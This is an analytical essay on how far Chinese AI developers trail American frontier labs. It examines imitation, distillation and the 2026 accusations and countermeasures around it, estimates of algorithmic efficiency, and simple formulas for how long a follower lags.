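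Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, while the American frontier is a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within a year of its first release, the MiMo series from the electronics maker Xiaomi handled almost a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure measures popularity, which depends on price as well as quality. But Gul's main point, that one or two failures would not remove China from the race, still holds.

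Having many developers doesn't help followers catch up if they all stall at the same point. In late 2025, the flagship models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stalled at about the same score. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot explains the stall by arguing that open-weight developers had mostly improved the later stages of training and kept using base models of around a trillion parameters. This would make their models converge and fall further behind the best closed ones.

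Results since then only partly support this. Kimi K2.6 came five and a half months after Kimi K2 Thinking and scored about 6 points higher, although it was no larger. The highest American score rose by about 8 points in the same period, so the gap in points widened, but slowly.

Moonshot responded by building a much larger model. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, with 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That is 2.8 times as many as V3, so each training token takes about 2.8 times as much computation. The price advantage for customers also shrank. o1-preview had cost 27 times as much per token as R1. K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrote so much text that running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests was only 29% cheaper than with Sol. Within days of the launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new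 subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

American companies again responded quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models for such moments, but Taboga finds no public evidence of it. By SemiAnalysis's count, OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up their releases, from a new model every 120 days on average to one every 51 days since 2025.

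Investors seem to have viewed K3 as a bigger threat to other followers than to the leaders. Z.ai's shares fell by 35% around the launch and MiniMax's by 17%, while Nvidia's fell by less than 5%. Other news also moved markets in those days, so K3 may not have caused all of these declines.

### Why following can be cheaper than leading

Followers know from the start that their goal is possible. Before o1-preview came out, a company that spent heavily on training a model to reason at length risked finding that it didn't work. Afterwards, followers only had to work out how to do it. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. By its measure, open-weight models have matched the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. That trend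 rests on only three eras, and each time the leaders had already moved beyond that first model when the followers matched it.

Followers that know what works can also avoid some failed experiments. Suppose a leader uses 70% of its research computation on experiments and 30% on the final run. A follower that can skip half of the experiments needs 65% as much computation to produce the same model. The saving has limits. MiniMax and Z.ai are followers, and they still used most of their research computation on work other than final runs.

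Published methods reduce the cost further. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The computation needed to develop those that took significant resources doubled every year. A company that reads about such a method avoids most of that computation. Chinese companies also learn from each other. DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained R1, and Moonshot's report on K3 cites DeepSeek V4.

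Experienced hires bring knowledge that papers leave out. The R1 paper lists several contributors as having left DeepSeek, and any rival that hired them gained some of what they had learned there.

### Could imitation ever produce a leader?

No Chinese company has yet held the overall lead, but several have led on particular tests. R1 shared first place in one of Arena's rankings within a week of its release. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's mix of four agentic benchmarks, although SemiAnalysis's own staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to leading on a broad index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three American flagships, including GPT-6 Astra, at 53.

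Simple arithmetic shows why copying alone can't put a follower in front. Suppose a follower reproduces everything the leader does after a delay of d months, while the frontier rises by r points a month. If the follower also adds g points through improvements of its own, its score relative to the leader's is

g − r × d

A follower that only imitates has a g of zero, so it stays behind for as long as the frontier keeps rising. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, a follower with a six-month delay is 7 points behind and needs more than 7 points of original improvement to take the lead. With a two-month delay, it needs more than about 2.3 points. Fast imitation can therefore bring a follower close enough that a modest improvement of its own puts it ahead.

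A follower has more room to invent when it copies a leader's method than when it copies the leader's answers. Taboga explains that a model trained to imitate another's behavior has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 10% of 20-step tasks but in 63% of 200-step tasks. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used trains a model on its own mistakes, and a teacher's ability doesn't limit the result. But this training needs a lot of computation and problems with checkable answers. When a follower publishes its inventions, as DeepSeek does, the leaders can use them too.

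One late starter, the American company xAI, has taken the overall lead. Founded in 2023, it set the record on Epoch AI's index with Grok 4 in July 2025 and held it for four weeks, until GPT-5 overtook it. Grok 4 led o3 by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Imitation alone does not explain xAI's lead. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's speculative estimates. Chinese companies can't easily use that much computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in a single year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

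## How much does distillation shrink a lead?

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. A former Alibaba engineer explains in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) that it suits developers short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times. A US official quoted there calls industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models is fairly strong. The evidence on how much capability they gained from it is much weaker, and nobody has measured how long their lag would have been without it.

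### Probabilities, text and grades

The word originally had a narrower meaning. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts, it comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's:

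L = Σ p_T(v) × ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The bird landed on the". The teacher gives "branch" 60%, "roof" 30% and "fence" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss L is then about 0.09, and it falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

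Closed services return text rather than the full set of probabilities. A developer using one writes prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. If the teacher happened to write "branch", the loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. The student can't learn from that single word that "roof" was half as likely. Averaged over many unfiltered answers, though, this loss equals L plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so both methods train the student towards the same target. Text is a noisier signal, so the student needs more examples. It learns more from text that includes a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer, but Google usually gives users only a summary of Gemini's traces, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

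A stronger model can also grade several of the student's answers to a question, and reinforcement learning then makes the better ones more likely. A grade carries far less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own attempts, including its mistakes. scaling01 counts this as distillation, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

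### How much passes from teacher to student?

In early experiments, small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style more than its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported that human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models gained little or nothing on tests of skills that the training answers did not cover well. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

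Distillation gave different results when it used reasoning traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 (teacher) |
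|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

On every test, the distilled model beat the one trained by trial and error but scored below its teacher. It also needed much less computation than the model trained by trial and error. Larger distilled models did better on AIME, scoring 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 69.7% with 14 billion.

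Most of the gain from distillation seems to come from the first examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave 53.3%, only one more correct answer out of 30, while the Gemini model scored 60%. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so they must mostly have taught it to use what it had already learned.

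More data still helps if a developer chooses it well. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million examples, about 10 billion tokens according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. The student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The best teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, even though DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on some of the tests. A developer that loses access to the best American model may therefore lose less than the difference in scores suggests.

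These experiments probably overstate how much distillation helps a company catch up with closed models. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning traces, while a customer of a closed service often gets only a summary. The students were also small models learning from much larger ones. A company building a flagship model with trillions of parameters still has to train the base model itself, and distilled answers mainly improve the later stages of training.

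### What the American companies disclosed

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, Taipei Times (2026) reports. In a memo on 12 February 2026, it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models to train its next generation. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, which quotes the memo. Google and Anthropic published figures the same month, and Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to senators in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

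| Reported by | Date | Developer accused | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2026 | None named | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges |

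Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. By comparison, DeepSeek's small student models needed about 800,000 examples. The exchanges attributed to Alibaba total 36 times that number, and those attributed to DeepSeek total less than a fifth of it. The comparison is rough because a single long programming task can take dozens of exchanges.

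Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which looks more like gathering training data than ordinary use.

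Outsiders can't check most of this, because the traffic records belong to the accusers, who compete with the accused. Chinese researchers' publications are open to checking, though, and Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the story that AsiaOne carried. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These documents confirm that the practice is common in China, but they don't confirm the volumes in the table or show how much the flagship models gained.

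Some of the accusations also go beyond their sources. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that Google had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. He cited Google's February report, but that report attributes the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world.

The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The advisory gets the timing wrong for DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI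 released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic. China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models too. Chen and Li also object that the agencies published no evidence. This is largely fair, since the advisory names models and skills but doesn't include the records behind them. In private talks that July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department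 that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment.

### Did it give Chinese models much of their capability?

The three US agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

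Independent researchers are also divided. Lambert thought in February that constant distillation probably explained a large part of how the best open models kept up, but that it mattered less as reinforcement learning grew. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold the effect. It holds that answers from a frontier model give a student model an efficient start in reasoning but aren't the main source of Chinese progress, and that losing them would not hold Chinese companies back much. The experiments fit both positions. A small amount of distilled data can raise scores a lot, but most easily when the base model is already good.

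Moonshot built stronger models than MiniMax, although Anthropic disclosed only about a quarter as many exchanges for it. This suggests that what a company does with the data matters more than how much it collects, but the evidence is weak because the counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service.

Another way to look for the effect is to check when Chinese progress sped up. scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American developers' since some time between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could the general advantage of following or the index's emphasis on skills that respond well to reinforcement learning. The analyst also compared the fastest-rising Chinese companies, which may have been lucky, and doesn't think the method gives a good estimate.

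Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, describes something closer to a comparison group. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation, and several smaller rivals that Anthropic did accuse have overtaken ByteDance's models, which fits the view that distillation gives a large advantage. But ByteDance did not fall far behind. Its Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the best Chinese model in Arena's voting in March 2026. ByteDance also differs from its rivals in size, products and priorities, so this one case can't establish how much distillation helps.

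Kimi K3 is the most discussed case. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so this data could have shaped only the last stage of training. The advisory also lists several earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for longer.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains K3's uneven results. K3 rivalled the leaders in coding and office work but scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the strongest American models. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of hacking at that level. These tests were run with the filters off, so the American models showed abilities that Moonshot, K3's developer, could not easily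 have copied.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for everything. K3 was also weak on FrontierMath, and safety filters don't block mathematics problems. Training that concentrated on coding and office tasks would produce the same profile without any distillation. Three months after K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. If the filters worked, most of that improvement must have come from something other than Claude's answers. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) had made a similar point in April, using the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample to a White House memo's claim that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

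### Why a student rarely overtakes its teacher

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training doesn't reward the student for being better. The student also arrives later, because its developer must first get access to the teacher and then spend weeks or months collecting answers, training and testing. If the teacher's developer keeps its best model in-house, the student learns from an older one. Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's campaign would help China reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview. But only selected defenders had access to that model at the time, so the exchanges presumably came from weaker versions of Claude.

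A student model can still beat its teacher on particular tests. The developer can keep only the teacher's correct answers, so the student learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average. It can also combine several teachers with different strengths, as the US agencies say the Chinese companies did. Using the teacher to grade the student's answers limits the student less than training it to copy the teacher's, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. The developer can also train the distilled model further with its own reinforcement learning.

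All of these routes to the lead require the follower to add something of its own. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little computing power will add more than the leaders do, noting that OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of it, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation can therefore cut a follower's lag from a year to a few months much more easily than it can put the follower ahead.

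### American measures against distillation

The companies were the first to act against distillation. Anthropic announced in February that it had built systems to detect it, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other developers. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. Google said that its defences could degrade the performance of a student model.

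The government followed with a White House memo on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. At the end of June, export controls still didn't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The September advisory told American companies to monitor for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn.

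After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation, many Chinese developers switched to distilling Google's newest models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Restrictions by one or two companies therefore do little to slow a follower as long as a third company's model is nearly as good to distill from.

There is one report of an actual delay. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to release it by the end of the year, and the same source blames a possible further slip into 2027 on new restrictions on computing power. So the safeguards account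 for at most a month or two of the delay so far. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

### How long would the lag be without it?

Answering this would require knowing how many points distillation adds to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. At its recent pace, the frontier gains a point in a little under a month. If distillation added 5 points to every Chinese flagship, losing it would lengthen the lag by about four months, and if it added 2 points, by less than two months. The lag would then stay at its new length. It would keep growing only if distillation also made Chinese companies improve faster and they could not replace it.

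Chinese labs cut off from the models they distil could probably replace some of the lost training data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback, because Chinese suppliers would produce the missing data. It would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot most, and large companies with data from their own products least. Open-weight models are another substitute. Anyone who runs one can read all its output probabilities and its full reasoning traces, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that such models may be easier to distil from. A Chinese company that switched to the best Chinese open-weight model would be learning from a weaker model, but could get more information from it.

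The crackdown of 2026 is the closest thing to a test, and so far it suggests a modest effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, after months of tighter defences, and had one of the shortest lags of any recent Chinese model. Z.ai's delay suggests a larger effect, but it is short. Developers could still use Gemini and had data from earlier campaigns, so a complete cut-off would slow them more than the crackdown has. An extra lag of one to four months seems a reasonable guess, with the smaller companies affected most.

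## Do cheaper training methods help followers or leaders more?

Distillation mainly helps followers, but leaders can use most other ways of making training cheaper just as well as followers can. A better model design or cleaner training data lets a follower reach an existing capability with less computation, and lets the leader train a more capable model with the computation it already has.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training computation yields, so it doubles when a new method gives the same results with half the computation. Most estimates also count better training data, which makes the word "algorithmic" a little misleading. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. A company that uses four times as much computation as a year ago, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the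 effective compute.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

The older estimates come from how well models predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and each token count for more every year, then found the yearly rate that best fit the data. The computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold gain each year. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be a factor of 22,000, although no two models in the data showed a gain that large.

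In their 2025 work on a common capability scale, Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead. They looked at three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, to see how much capability rises with computation alone. Each 2.7-fold increase (a factor of *e*) was worth 0.168 units. Frontier models improved by another 0.297 units a year that extra computation did not explain, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

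e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The three families gave very different answers, which is why the range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

Several other estimates appeared in 2025 and 2026. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on one multiple-choice test and found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects further estimates, including those by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and by Aaron Scher, and adds a best guess for all stages of training.

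| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 3.5× | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.65× |

The ranges for Scher and Epoch AI are 80% intervals, while the narrow one for Patel and Han is a single standard deviation. The range for the 2024 study is wider than the original because it uses updated data.

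The uncertainty is so large partly because companies seldom disclose how much computation they used and few models can be compared directly. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, and Epoch AI estimates that it used a fifth of the training computation. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but require other assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

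Agreement between estimates is less reassuring than it looks because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes, the estimates clustered around three or four measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, also found about threefold a year, but for the cost of running models.

The relevant measure for a follower is how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Scher estimated this directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. For each capability level, Scher tracked the least computation any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. A weighted average over the levels gave the 60-fold figure in the title, while the table shows Scher's more cautious overall guess. The computation needed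 to catch up can fall faster than the frontier advances, because some savings, such as those from distillation, are available only to followers.

### Do the biggest training runs gain the most?

If training had become ten times more efficient every year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models' designs are not that different. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to find out where the measured gains came from by removing improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

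Most of the individual changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the changes produced a measured gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

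They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more computation to reach. By contrast, removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 left the slope almost unchanged, so those improvements help small and large runs about equally.

When the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between parameters and training data, which researchers adopted in 2022, multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions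 might yield only a 20-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with the most computing power. That is true of the gains they measured, but such gains widen the leader's advantage in capability without necessarily lengthening the follower's lag in months. Suppose a tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points of capability, so that a leader with ten times the follower's computation is 10 points ahead. If a new design raises the return to 15 points for everyone, the lead grows to 15 points. But each year's growth in computation now also brings both companies 50% more points, so once both have adopted the design, the follower needs as many months as before to cover the distance. Such gains lengthen the lag only if the follower's computing power grows more slowly than the leader's.

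The experiments were also very small, with models of at most 29 million parameters. The researchers extrapolated the LSTM results to about 100,000 times more compute than they tested. The two main changes still account for most of the gains even if the difference in slopes is off by 25%, but nobody has checked that the curves stay straight over that range. Epoch AI gives the scale argument substantial weight but doesn't consider it settled, noting that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that improvement more easily than the scale argument does.

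Better data might even help small developers more than large ones. In Patel and Han's runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, better datasets made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, against 3.7 times for better model recipes. Beren Millidge had already argued that data was important in his essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text and need far more text overall. If so, the savings from filtering shrink with scale, while some other savings grow.

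Their yearly figure of 1.6-fold is probably too low for the frontier, because small training runs don't show improvements that help only at scale. The team also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, but there is too little public data to tell whether its efficiency gains are greater in large runs.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training can spread a capability without letting followers catch up. They combine better training methods and cheaper chips into one measure of how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training. When this measure improves, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Each developer, including the one with the largest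 budget, can also get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But by then the leading companies had moved on to harder problems.

If a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and training methods become three times as efficient every year, the leader will reach a capability that needs 250 units of effective compute after ten months. The follower will reach it after almost three years. By then the leader will have about 2,500 units of effective compute, still ten times as many as the follower, because neither company has increased its spending and both have gained by the same factor.

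Pilz and colleagues argue that followers can catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement has almost no value. Near such a ceiling, the leader can't turn greater efficiency into a better product, while followers keep approaching the same limit. Much routine office work and programming may reach that point well before hard research does. But in contests such as trading or litigation, a small advantage can decide who wins, so even a slight lead keeps its value.

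### How long should a follower lag?

The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the lag. Suppose the leader reaches a capability with an amount of computation C, when the follower has only C/k. Each year the computation needed for that capability falls by a factor a, and the follower's computation grows by a factor c. After T years the follower needs C/a^T and has (C/k) × c^T. It catches up with the leader's old position when these are equal, which happens when (a × c)^T = k. Taking natural logarithms gives

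T = ln k / (ln a + ln c)

The denominator is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor of effective compute. With a tenfold gap in compute and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a follower whose compute doesn't grow needs 2.30/1.10 ≈ 2.1 years. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, about the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, it needs 2.30/2.48 ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of efficiency gain, always with k = 10.

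| Efficiency gain per year | Lag from efficiency alone | Lag if computation also grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 59 months | 15 months |
| 3× | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

Faster progress in shared methods therefore shortens the follower's lag in months, even though the leader benefits by the same factor. The lag also grows more slowly than the gap in computation. If efficiency triples and computation quadruples each year, a hundredfold gap gives a lag of 22 months, only twice that of a tenfold gap.

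The formula assumes that capability depends on effective compute alone, that the follower can use every new method immediately, and that methods work equally well at every scale. It also assumes that the leader's and follower's computing power grow at the same pace, so that k stays constant. If the follower's computing power grows more slowly, the follower takes longer to reach each new capability than the last.

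The observed lags of four to eight months are shorter than the 11 months in the standard example. At the standard rates, a six-month lag corresponds to an effective gap of

12^(6/12) ≈ 3.5

If the true gap in computation is tenfold, followers must be making up a factor of about three another way. Distillation is an obvious candidate, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap "several times". Followers also save computation by avoiding some of the leader's failed experiments. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the formula gives 7.5 months, which leaves little to explain. Efficiency estimates are too uncertain to show which case is right.

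The formula fails when there is a sudden breakthrough. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much training computation as DeepSeek-R1, but R1 arrived only a little over four months after o1-preview. The formula would give a gap that short only if efficiency improved about 150-fold a year. More likely, reasoning was a new method in which even a little extra training brought a large gain, and DeepSeek's base model was already very efficient.

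### How quickly do methods spread?

Leading American companies publish much less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs and other companies making the same discoveries.

Suppose the follower gets each of the leader's improvements after a delay of d years. The formula becomes

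T = (ln k + d × ln a) / (ln a + ln c)

At the standard rates, a six-month delay adds 2.7 months to the lag, and the follower's growing computing power makes up for the rest. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same delay adds 3.7 months.

This also limits how long secrets can have lasted on average. Even if the two sides had equal computing power and secrecy caused all of a six-month lag, secrets would have lasted about 14 months at the standard rates, or ten months if efficiency improves tenfold a year. The true figure should be lower, since the leaders have more computing power. However, secrets could have lasted longer than this estimate if distillation gave followers some of the results of methods they didn't know.

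If followers never learned the new methods and invented none of their own, their lag would grow by more than five months a year. It has not grown anywhere near that fast since 2023, although the leaders have become more secretive.

Individual cases also suggest delays of months rather than years. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. In SemiAnalysis's tests of agentic work, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. These delays measure how long followers took to match results, possibly by different methods. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

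Both leaders and followers gain when researchers change employers. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but the leaders can usually pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If one side shares its methods and the other keeps them secret, the secretive side should also gradually benefit.

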